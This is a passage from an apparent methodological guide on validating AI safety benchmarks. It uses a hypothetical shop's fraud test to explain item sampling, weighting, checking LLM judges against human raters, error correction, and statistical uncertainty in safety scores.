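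Keeping the second and third levels apart lets more people contribute. A fraud investigator who has never seen a judge prompt can read the four signs and object that confirming whether an email address has an account also helps a thief. People with disabilities might point out that the list for demeaning text leaves out the habit of calling them "inspirational". These objections concern the concept, so improving the judge would not resolve them. If the judge misses deceptive text in Polish, however, the concept may be fine and the instrument needs fixing.

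Wallach and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the first level to the third. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotyping benchmarks that define a stereotype only in general terms. The crowdworkers therefore had to rely on their own ideas, for example about whether a factually true generalisation is a stereotype. The resulting scores mix several definitions, which nobody can separate afterwards.

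### Building the content evidence

The framework does not cover the choice of items, because social scientists often start with existing data. A chatbot's tester has to create or select the items, and content evidence shows how well they represent the domain.

The shop should begin with a written description of the domain, based on its fraud records, interviews with investigators and old chats between customers and human staff. The description should cover the kinds of fraud and how requests vary. Some customers state their purpose openly, while others reveal it over several messages, and an experienced fraudster asks more specific questions than someone tempted to try fraud for the first time. The test items are a sample from this domain.

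Next comes a table of content categories with weights. The figures here are invented, and each category has 40 items:

| Kind of fraud | A typical request | Share of known attempts | Share of known losses | Unsafe responses out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False refund claims | A report of damage that never happened | 35% | 10% | 1 |
| Card fraud | How to dispute a payment for goods the customer has kept | 25% | 20% | 0 |
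| Account takeover | A change of email address on a former partner's account | 20% | 30% | 1 |
| Impersonation of the shop | A text message asking people to re-enter their card details | 15% | 30% | 4 |
| Forwarding of stolen goods | An advert recruiting people to post parcels on | 5% | 10% | 6 |

To get an overall unsafe rate, the tester multiplies the rate in each category by the category's weight and adds the results. Equal weights give 6.0%. Weighting by attempts gives 3.6%, because the assistant does worst on requests that customers seldom make, and weighting by losses gives 5.5%. If the pass mark were 5%, the same 200 responses would pass under one weighting and fail under the other two. The shop therefore has to choose and justify the weights before it sees any responses. It should also report the five separate rates, because if the requirement covers each kind of fraud, 6 failures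 out of 40 in one category are unacceptable under any weighting.

The number of items in a category does not have to match its weight. If only 5% of the items concerned stolen goods, there would be ten of them, too few to estimate the rate for that category precisely. Using the same number of items in each category, but weighting the categories unequally, avoids this problem. The weights will still be rough, because fraud records contain only detected fraud.

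Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, also recommend accounting for how common each kind of request is. They multiply the share of requests a model does not refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations. The shop would do better to use the share of responses that help, because an assistant can fail to refuse and still say nothing useful.

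Weighting by exposure can also change what a score measures. Yu and colleagues applied their advice in a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. For suicide attempts resulting in injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell short of a good response in 12.5% of cases. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, largely because the calculation assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. That burden matters to a public health authority, but a certifier who wants to know how a particular model behaves should leave its popularity out of the score.

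People who know the domain should review the items after they are written. The shop might recruit three fraud investigators and two experienced customer-service agents, at least one of whom reads Polish. Each reviewer assigns every item to a category without seeing the author's label, rates its relevance from 1 to 4, and says whether the customer's purpose is clear. The shop could keep an item if at least four of the five reviewers choose the same category and rate its relevance 3 or higher, and rewrite or drop the rest. It should save the ratings and the rejected items so that an assessor can see what the reviewers disagreed about.

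Rating items one by one cannot reveal that a whole type of fraud is missing, so the reviewers also need to compare the full set with the written domain, preferably after listing the frauds they have met in the past year. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest red-teaming as another way to find gaps. If the shop's red team gets the AI to help with a fraud that fits none of the table's categories, the table is incomplete.

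Finally, the shop should record everything it left out of the test, with the reason and the effect on the claim. Leaving out voice calls because the assistant handles only text does not affect the claim. But if customers can upload photographs, and the shop left out forged photographs of damage because they are hard to produce, the certificate has to mention the exclusion.

### What reviews of existing benchmarks found

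Few published benchmarks come with this much evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of the rest. A team of 29 expert reviewers checked the remaining 522, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about how each benchmark defined, sampled and scored what it measured.

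Of these papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they meant to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the papers gave a widely agreed definition. A contested definition is not necessarily a fault, because people will always disagree about terms like "harmlessness", and a tester who commits to one meaning at least lets others challenge it. It is harder to defend giving no definition at all, as in 21.8% of the papers.

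Convenience sampling, or using whatever items are easy to get, was common. It was the only sampling method in 12.3% of the papers and one of several in another 27.0%, while 17.1% used at least some random sampling. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with mathematics problems from an exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on these problems does not predict how it will handle larger numbers.

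Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity. All these percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences, and those benchmarks may be better or worse.

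Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a short checklist:

1. Define the phenomenon, say what the definition excludes, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, and control for other skills that the tasks demand, such as following a strict answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of possible tasks, and include variations in wording that are known to affect models.
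4. If the items come from an older dataset, say so, explain the changes and compare results on the two versions.
5. Prepare for contamination, where test items end up in a model's training data, by checking for it and keeping some items secret.
6. Justify the number of items and report the uncertainty of the scores.
7. Analyse the errors to see whether they come from the phenomenon or from something else.
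8. Justify the benchmark's validity by explaining the choices that led from the definition to the tasks and scores.

The team suggests publishing the completed checklist with the benchmark, along with an explanation for each skipped item. An assessor could ask for the checklist before spending time on the results. But a completed checklist shows only that the developer considered each point, so the assessor still has to judge the answers.

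Most of those benchmarks measure capabilities such as reasoning, and only 8.1% concern alignment. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks that the developers had identified in advance, mostly with fixed prompts. Just two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Fixed items are reasonable for a compliance test because every provider should face the same requirement. But the report then has to state which risks the items do not cover, and only 34% of the benchmarks included this information.

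Definitions were weak too. Only 38% of the safety benchmarks based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Scoring was often crude, with 79% of all 210 benchmarks relying mainly or entirely on the share of responses in one of two classes, such as harmful and harmless. The shop's test has this weakness, since it counts a false damage report for a £20 cable the same as the disclosure of a stranger's home address. Grading by severity is better only if there is a sound reason for the levels. Of the 36 benchmarks that distinguished levels of severity, 14 gave a principled reason for them. The other 22 relied on their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or gave no reason.

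Yu and colleagues also found that 68% of the benchmarks use isolated single exchanges, which is unrealistic for a customer who reveals his purpose gradually. They describe their counts as indicative because people coded the benchmarks by hand. Even if the 34% were really 45%, a certifier still couldn't learn from most safety benchmarks what they leave out.

### How poor item selection shows

Categories taken from a company's usage policy may not match the legal requirement, because the policy lists what the company forbids its own customers to do, partly for commercial reasons. Developers may be tempted to use a policy anyway because it is public and already divided into headings. Working from a heading such as "fraud and scams", the shop might write items about romance scams and pyramid schemes, which will rarely come up in its assistant's conversations, and overlook false refund claims.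 An assessor can check for this by matching every category to a sentence in the requirement, and every sentence to a category. If the categories match the policy's headings better than they match the requirement, the developer probably copied them from the policy.

A single label can also cover different kinds of prompts. Yu and colleagues cite work by Ghosh and colleagues in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, such as operational planning and role-play. A model might refuse nearly all the prompts in one group and few in another, so its overall refusal rate for the label would depend on how many prompts of each type the developer collected.

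Datasets also tend to fill with hostile or explicit prompts, because a word search finds them easily, but people who commit fraud are usually polite. "Help me rip off these idiots" is easy to refuse, while "My parcel came this morning, how should I word the message saying it didn't?" contains no offensive word and is much closer to the messages the shop's assistant will receive. A tester can check for this problem by running a simple word filter over the items. If the filter catches nearly all of them, a model could pass by reacting to vocabulary alone. Rewriting the hostile items politely and running them again would show how much of the low unsafe rate depends on tone.

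Developers also reuse old datasets under new names. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of the papers reused data from existing benchmarks, and 7.7% took their items only from another benchmark. Suppose a developer takes a general collection of harmful prompts from 2022, keeps those that contain "scam" or "fraud", and calls the result a retail fraud benchmark. The name matches the shop's claim, but the items may not mention an order, a refund or a parcel. The prompts may also have been in the models' training data, and any other test built from the same collection will have the same gaps. An assessor should therefore ask where each item came from, search for a few dozen items in older datasets, and compare the items with the written domain.

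## Check the scorer against human judgement

The electronics shop has written its items and defined help with fraud, but it will use an LLM judge to label conversations as unsafe. If the judge is wrong often enough, the result will be unreliable even if the items are good. The shop can check how often the judge is wrong by having people label some of the same conversations.

### Kinds of scorer and their usual errors

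The simplest scorer is a rule, such as one that marks a response safe if it contains "I can't help with that". This rule passes an assistant that refuses and then writes the false damage report, and it fails one that changes the subject.

A classifier is a model trained on labelled responses to sort new ones into safe and unsafe. It tends to do well on responses like those in its training data and worse on unfamiliar ones, such as those containing Polish slang. An LLM judge can follow a new rubric without further training, but it may react to tone or length instead of content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which an apology at the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Human raters get tired, skim long answers and may not recognise a detail that a fraudster would find useful.

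A scorer's published accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on a new test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four safety scorers with thousands of human labels on responses that four models gave under attack. The scorers were often little better than chance, although earlier work had reported high agreement between such scorers and people. Scoring can be harder in these conditions because attacks can produce garbled text, models differ in style, and subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence. The sample was also unusually hard because it contained only responses that another judge had already flagged, which excluded most plain refusals.

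### A rubric, a sample and several raters

The human raters need a written rubric, and the judge should use the same one. The shop's rubric would explain its four signs of help, with examples that fall just inside and just outside each. It also has to settle how to score difficult cases, such as a refusal followed by a usable template, advice anyone could find with a search, or instructions that would not work. The raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, because they were judging whether the model had complied. The shop's definition requires help that makes the deception easier, so its raters might mark the same response safe.

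Unsafe responses are rare, so a random sample contains too few of them to estimate how many the judge misses. If 2% of conversations are unsafe, a random sample of 400 will include about eight. The shop should label a random sample and add unsafe conversations from red-team sessions, older versions of the assistant or a model trained to comply with unsafe requests, for example. These additions should include partial and hedged help, because a judge that catches a ten-step guide to refund fraud may still miss one useful hint in the middle of a refusal. Labelling only the conversations that the judge flagged would reveal its false alarms but none of its misses, although it would be quicker.

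At least three people should then mark every response independently, without seeing the judge's mark or the name of the model, because a single rater's marks can't show where people disagree. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), nine people marked 40 responses, but only one person marked each of the other 819. (MLCommons is a non-profit that publishes AI benchmarks, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards.) The nine agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88. They agreed less on the two judgements behind it, which were whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable (0.54) and whether it helps someone carry it out (0.63).

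### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters each mark 20 of 500 responses unsafe, but only ten of these are the same. The raters agree on 480 responses, or 96%, which sounds excellent. Yet of the 30 responses that at least one of them called unsafe, they agree on ten. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater had placed the same number of marks at random. In the example, p_e is 0.04² + 0.96², or 0.923, which gives a kappa of 0.48. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with more than two raters.

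Kappa can mislead too, because a few disagreements lower it sharply when one label dominates. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, compared GPT-4o's labels with people's. They had high raw agreement on whether responses were relevant, but kappa was only 0.63 because nearly all the responses were relevant. The shop should therefore publish kappa with an interval and the underlying counts. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate phones, gives such intervals for its two expert raters. On the 40 borderline cases, the interval for kappa ran from 0.57 to 0.91, so 40 cases are too few to tell moderate from excellent agreement.

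Low agreement between people also makes it hard to tell whether a scorer is right. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, ten people judged whether each item broke a given safety rule. Their individual answers matched the dataset's labels for 88.1% of the original requests but only 72.6% of the models' responses. If the shop's raters differed this much, it should check the rubric before concluding that the scorer is wrong.

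### When the raters disagree

The shop should calculate agreement before the raters discuss anything, and then find out why they differed. If a rater made a slip, the shop only needs to correct it. If two raters read a rule differently, the shop should rewrite the rule and have people mark the affected responses again. If the raters did not know whether a detail would help a card thief, a fraud investigator should decide.

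Some responses will still be borderline. A majority vote can settle them, but the shop should keep the original marks and calculate the unsafe rate twice, once counting the borderline responses as safe and once as unsafe. If only one rate is below the pass mark, the result depends on what counts as help, and more testing will not resolve that.

Dropping the responses that human raters disagree on makes a scorer look better than it is. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use computers, compares its scorer with people only on the 210 of 216 records on which both raters agreed. Leaving out six records makes little difference, but a test with many borderline responses would lose the ones that are hard to score. Rechecking only the responses on which the scorer and the human label differ has a similar effect, because it misses the mistakes they share.

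### From the flagged share to the true unsafe rate

A scorer's sensitivity (Se) is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of safe responses that it does not flag. Making a scorer flag more readily tends to raise its sensitivity and lower its specificity. Maple and colleagues tuned their scorer to miss few unsafe responses. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and falsely flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

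If p is the true unsafe rate, the flagged share q consists of the unsafe responses that the scorer catches and the safe ones that it wrongly flags:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

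Suppose the shop runs 1,000 conversations, in proportion to known fraud attempts, and the judge flags 36, so q is 3.6%. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the estimated unsafe rate is 0.016 / 0.78, or about 2.1%. This means the judge caught roughly 16 unsafe conversations, missed about four and flagged about 20 harmless ones. If the specificity were 0.97 and the sensitivity stayed the same, the estimate would fall to 0.006 / 0.77, or about 0.8%.

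One point of specificity therefore changes the estimate by 1.3 points. Lowering sensitivity by ten points, from 0.80 to 0.70, raises it only from 2.1% to 2.4% if specificity stays at 0.98. Specificity matters more because nearly all the conversations are safe. A one-point drop in specificity adds about ten false alarms among the roughly 980 safe conversations, whereas the same drop in sensitivity adds only about 0.2 misses among the 21 unsafe ones. The shop could remove most false alarms with little effort by having people check all 36 flags, but this would not find the four unsafe conversations the scorer missed.

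When unsafe responses are common, sensitivity matters more. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in a domain. If a scorer missed a quarter of harmful responses, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score only about 71% and would not be classed as universal.

### Uncertainty in the scorer's error rates

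The shop knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity only from the labelled sample. Lee and colleagues include this in the variance of the corrected rate. With unsafe as the positive result, their formula is:

Var(p) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m_safe + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m_unsafe] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of test responses, and m_safe and m_unsafe are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses in the labelled sample. Suppose people have labelled 300 conversations as safe and 100 as unsafe. A specificity of 0.98 means that the judge wrongly flagged six of the 300 safe ones. Three more wrong flags would lower the specificity to 0.97 and the estimated unsafe rate from 2.1% to 0.8%.

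If the shop knew both error rates exactly, the 95% interval around 2.1% would run from about 0.6% to 3.5%. With these samples it runs from zero to about 4.5%. Labelling ten times as many unsafe conversations would hardly narrow it, but labelling ten times as many safe ones would narrow it to roughly 0.4% to 3.7%. These figures are approximate. Lee and colleagues give an adjusted interval for small samples and a method for dividing the labelling budget.

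The correction also assumes that the scorer has the same error rates on the test as on the labelled sample, which does not hold for the jailbreak benchmark. On the labelled sample, its scorer flagged 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones. At those rates it would flag at least 37.9% of any mixture, but it flagged only 18.65% of responses under attack. The formula therefore gives an impossible unsafe rate of −42%. The safe responses in the labelled sample were probably harder to judge than those in the benchmark. Maple and colleagues warn against treating their unsafe rates as precise. They grade each system relative to a reference system so that some of the error cancels, but acknowledge that it may not cancel equally for every system.

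The same judge's error rates can differ greatly depending on which model it is grading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well judges could tell right from wrong answers to exam questions, using sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In the same study, applying one set of error rates to two models led to a confident conclusion that the worse one was better.

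A certifier therefore needs human labels for responses from the system under test, divided by harm category. For *IndicSafe* (2026), which tests models in South Asian languages, people labelled 3,000 responses balanced across harm categories, languages and models. Smaller samples soon leave too few responses in each group. The shop's five kinds of fraud in two languages make ten groups. If one group has 30 unsafe responses and the judge catches 24, the judge's sensitivity for that group could be from about 63% to 90%. The shop may pool groups with similar error rates, but it should publish the separate figures so that others can check whether pooling was reasonable.

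### Consistent judges that are wrong

A judge that gives the same marks on every run may be repeating the same mistakes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgements, mostly choices between two responses. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent across runs, at 0.992. But it favoured responses for their position, with the first response's share of wins 19 percentage points away from an even split. The shop's judge sees one conversation at a time, so it cannot have this bias, but it could just as consistently mark responses safe because they are polite.

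Norman and colleagues also found that raw agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. Chance explains only part of this gap, although they attribute the gap to it. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report 0.48. Their raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, which kappa apparently includes. On RewardBench, which has two possible answers and no ties, the average gap was about ten points, close to what the kappa formula predicts. A report on a scorer should include raw agreement and kappa calculated from the same responses.

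Measurements of consistency can also be wrong. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports that judges sent the same requests several times at first gave identical answers in 99.8% of cases, because the service was returning stored copies. Anyone who missed the stored copies would have concluded that the judges almost never vary.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking a judge's consistency first, and comparing it with people only if it passes. This order saves human labour, but the comparison with people is still necessary. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that judges which rightly ignored changes in style often missed changes in substance. Judges matched on high stability scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant changes and 0.319 for noticing relevant ones. The shop can run the same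 kind of check with pairs of conversations. In one pair, the second version is only more polite. In another, it adds the single sentence that makes a fraud work. The judge's mark should change only for the second pair.

### How far the result depends on the choice of judge

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures how much a safety score depends on the way testers produce it. Four models gave 141 usable responses to 36 prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark. Three LLM judges scored the responses repeatedly, at different temperatures and with five wordings of their instructions. Messing then used a statistical model to divide the variance of the average score among these factors and their combinations.

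Differences in how strict the judges were overall accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Disagreement about particular responses (the item-by-judge interaction) added 16.7%, and judges' differing reactions to the instructions added 12.4%. Differences between responses within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%, and the wording of the instructions on its own for less than 0.5%. Judges had little reason to disagree about most of the responses, since 94% were safe, and the variance came mainly from the borderline ones.

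Messing recommends first running a small pilot that combines several plausible judges, instructions and settings, and then spending the budget on whichever of these makes the scores vary most. For these data, the best value was three judges and three wordings, with no repeated runs. This cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A tester with no extra money could cut it by 9% by using fewer items and more judges.

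The percentages depend on which judges are on the panel. With any one judge removed, the three judge-related shares together made up between 68% and 83% of the variance. The method also measures disagreement rather than error, so three judges who all made the same mistake would appear very precise. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that taking a majority vote of five runs of one weak judge raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the runs repeated the same errors. Messing notes that AILuminate has used a single deterministic evaluator since version 1.2. Its scores no longer vary between runs, but another reasonable evaluator might still give a different result.

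Improving the judges' instructions can cost less than adding judges. On the same MT-Bench prompts, Anand replaced a general rubric with the benchmark's own template, a ten-point scale and reference answers. This cut the number of judges needed for a conventional level of reliability from 18 to three without raising the cost of each call.

### Errors in answer keys

Some tests compare responses with an answer key instead of asking a judge, and keys contain errors too. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for these errors with item response theory, a method from educational testing that relates a respondent's ability to the chance of answering an item correctly. Stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones, so if they match it less often on an item, the key may be wrong for that item.

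The study used the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. For each item, it compared how well two curves fitted the answers, one on which the strongest models always match the key and one on which they never do. A language model that weighed the opinions of several strong models judged that 95% of the 200 items that best fitted the second curve had wrong labels. Mistakes that those models share could have affected this result. In one item, the response marked as better in the key stated that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan.

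Many errors came from mechanical rules, such as rewarding a response for its format, and others came from older datasets. Some items had no single best answer. The seven benchmarks include RewardBench and JudgeBench, which Norman and colleagues used to test judges, so a good judge may have lost marks there for correct judgements.

This method needs answers from many models and cannot use items that all the models answer the same way, which rules out many safety items. A developer can get most of the benefit by rechecking the items on which the ten strongest models most often disagree with the answer key. In the same study, 91.5% of the top 200 items found this way had wrong labels. The human labels used to validate a judge are also an answer key, so they should be checked the same way.

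### Minimum evidence and new judge versions

Before accepting a result from an automated scorer, a certifier should ask for at least:

- the rubric, and the scorer's exact version, instructions and settings;
- the source of the labelled sample, with the numbers of safe and unsafe responses;
- the human raters' agreement before discussion, as counts and as kappa or alpha;
- sensitivity and specificity with intervals, for the system under test and each harm category;
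- the unsafe rate before and after correction, with an interval that includes the scorer's uncertainty;
- the result from at least one other judge on the same responses.

This evidence covers one version of the scorer, and a newer version is not necessarily better. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of the MiniMax models as judges and found no reliable improvement in any of nine comparisons. A newer version can also have the same overall accuracy but make fewer misses and more false alarms, which would change the shop's unsafe rate considerably.

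The shop should rerun the whole labelled sample whenever the judge model, its instructions, its settings or the software that reads its verdicts changes. The software matters because, in one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, such software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for response A. The shop should compare the marks one by one, recalculate both error rates and rescore any earlier results it wants to compare with new ones. It also needs new human labels if the rubric changes or if a new system under test gives responses that differ from those in the sample.

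An organisation that cannot fix the version of a hosted judge should rerun the judge on the labelled sample with every test, in case the supplier has updated it. It should decide beforehand how many changed marks would make it stop and revalidate. With 300 safe conversations in the sample, that number has to be very small, because three new false alarms would change the estimated unsafe rate by more than a percentage point.

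## Estimate how much the score would vary on retesting

Suppose the electronics shop tests its assistant in March and gets an unsafe rate of 4%, just under the 5% limit for passing. An assessor repeats the test in June and gets 7%. The assistant may have become worse, or the two tests may have differed in some way that nobody wrote down. A certifier who sees only the March result needs to know how much it would change if another competent tester repeated the test.

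### What can change between two tests

Seven things commonly change:

- the sampled responses, because a model that picks its words partly at random can refuse a request on Monday and comply on Tuesday;
- the items, if the assessor writes a new set to the same plan;
- the wording of each item, such as "parcel not here, refund pls" instead of "My parcel has not arrived";
- the response format, which may let the model write freely or make it choose from a list;
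- the surrounding software, including the system prompt, tools and filters;
- the date, since the company that hosts a model may replace it;
- the laboratory, because two teams can read the same instructions and write different code.

Sometimes the model changes without the tester asking for it. Gringras (2026, *Safety Under Scaffolding*) discarded 2,000 responses from a test of Gemini 3 Pro because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated them.

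Rerunning the same test on the same day changes only the sampled responses. If the rate hardly changes, the test is repeatable, but the other six sources of variation could still be large. Suppose all the shop's test items are in formal English, and the assistant refuses formal requests but helps customers who write in slang. Fifty reruns would give nearly the same low rate. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, explains that agreement between runs generalises only to the same prompt and model.

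Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next word, makes reruns look even more consistent, but it hides variation that customers will see if the product runs at a higher temperature. It also doesn't guarantee identical results. Messing cites work in which accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points because of differences in computing infrastructure.

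In Messing's safety and political-ideology data, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that also included variation from the choice of judge and wording. Adding items narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce the error from using one judge and one wording, so the interval misses the true value more often.

### Items that resemble one another

Testers usually calculate the standard error of an unsafe rate p from n items as √(p(1 − p)/n). The formula assumes that the items are independent, which is rarely true when a developer has generated them in bulk from templates.

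Suppose the shop has 1,200 prompts, ten from each of 120 templates. One template is "Write to the shop saying that my [product] arrived [damaged]", and its ten prompts differ only in the product and the damage. An assistant that fails the prompt about a kettle will probably also fail the one about a toaster. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if results from the same template are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if prompts from the same template always get the same result.

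With m prompts per template, the design effect is:

D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.3, D is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,200 prompts give about as much information as 1,200 / 3.7 = 324 independent ones. At an unsafe rate of 5%, the standard error rises from 0.63 to 1.21 percentage points, and the 95% interval widens from 3.8–6.2% to 2.6–7.4%.

At an unsafe rate of 5%, a correlation of 0.3 means that if one prompt from a template gets an unsafe response, another from the same template has about a 34% chance of getting one too, compared with 5% if there were no correlation.

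Writing more prompts from the same templates hardly helps. Twenty per template would double the test to 2,400 prompts but raise the effective number only from 324 to 358, and even an unlimited supply could not raise it above 120 / 0.3 = 400. Writing another 120 templates would double the effective number to 649. A report should therefore state both the number of items and the number of templates or source documents they came from.

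The shop can estimate ρ from its own results. Sixty unsafe responses scattered over 50 templates would suggest a correlation near zero. If all 60 came from eight templates, ρ would be about 0.7 and the standard error about 1.7 points. The shop can also bootstrap instead of using the formula. It draws 120 templates at random with replacement, keeps all ten prompts from each, recalculates the unsafe rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of those rates shows how uncertain the original rate is.

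Test items can be related in ways that are harder to see than a shared template. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found items whose results were more correlated than the models' underlying abilities could explain. The models were also similar to one another, because many were modified copies of a few originals. A developer who reports that a test gave stable results on 50 models should say how many families those models belong to.

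### The items in the test and the items beyond it

Even with unrelated items, the right standard error depends on what the rate is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those.

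Suppose again that the items in the invented 200-item test are unrelated, and that the same eight get an unsafe response on every run while the other 192 never do. The unsafe rate on these 200 items is exactly 4%. But another 200 items might contain four such failures or fourteen, and the 95% interval for the unsafe rate in the wider population of items runs from about 1.3% to 6.7%. Running each item five times would not narrow this interval, because every run would give the same results.

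If instead every item had the same 4% chance of failing on each run, running each item five times would be as good as using five times as many items, and the standard error would fall from 1.4 to 0.6 points. Real tests lie between these two cases. A pilot with a few runs per item will show whether the shop should add runs or items. Messing found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, running each question three times left 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget first on more questions and then on more wordings.

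A certificate nearly always concerns the wider population, since customers will not send the shop's 200 items. Testers often report one number without saying whether it estimates accuracy on the test items or across the wider population. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy if the items are independent, but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

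Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, a standard method in other fields. In the simplest version, for a safety test:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a − d

P is the chance that a system responds safely to an item, a is the system's overall tendency to respond safely, and d is how hard the item is to handle safely. The model treats the difficulties as random draws from a population, so it can estimate results for items outside the test. Keller and colleagues show, using 22 language models and three benchmarks, that this approach can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages do.

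It can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, they answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more between questions.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how item difficulties are distributed. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions, but a safety test with eight failures provides little data for doing so. Neither method helps if the items are a poor sample.

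### Several sources of error at once

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others developed for educational tests, provides a way to estimate in one analysis how much of the variation in scores comes from items, wordings and other conditions. Each kind of condition is called a facet.

In an invented study, a certifier tests the assistants of ten shops. Each answers the same five sets of fraud items, and each set exists in three wordings: formal, casual and terse. The study is "crossed" because every assistant meets every combination, which gives 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 unsafe rates. From these the certifier can estimate seven variance components, here in squared percentage points:

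| Component | What it means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants | Some assistants are safer than others | 4.0 |
| Item sets | One set is harder for every assistant | 1.0 |
| Wordings | One wording gets more unsafe responses from every assistant | 3.0 |
| Assistants × item sets | Different sets trip up different assistants | 1.0 |
| Assistants × wordings | Different wordings trip up different assistants | 2.0 |
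| Item sets × wordings | A set is harder in one wording than in another | 0.2 |
| Everything else | Three-way combinations and chance | 1.8 |

Only the first component reflects real differences in safety. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) estimates the same seven effects for essays, with people in place of assistants, and tasks and raters as the facets.

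The next step is to project the error for designs that nobody has run yet. Averaging over several item sets or wordings divides the matching components by the number used. Two kinds of error matter. Relative error contains only the components that change the assistants' order, which are the two interactions involving assistants and the residual:

relative error = 1.0/sets + 2.0/wordings + 1.8/(sets × wordings)

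Absolute error adds the components that move every assistant's rate up or down together:

absolute error = relative error + 1.0/sets + 3.0/wordings + 0.2/(sets × wordings)

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which is the variance between assistants divided by the sum of that variance and the error. The generalizability coefficient, G, uses relative error, and the index of dependability, Φ, uses absolute error. The last column below is the square root of the absolute error.

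| Design | G | Φ | Standard error of one assistant's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 set, 1 wording | 0.45 | 0.31 | 3.0 points |
| 4 sets, 1 wording | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.4 points |
| 1 set, 4 wordings | 0.67 | 0.52 | 1.9 points |
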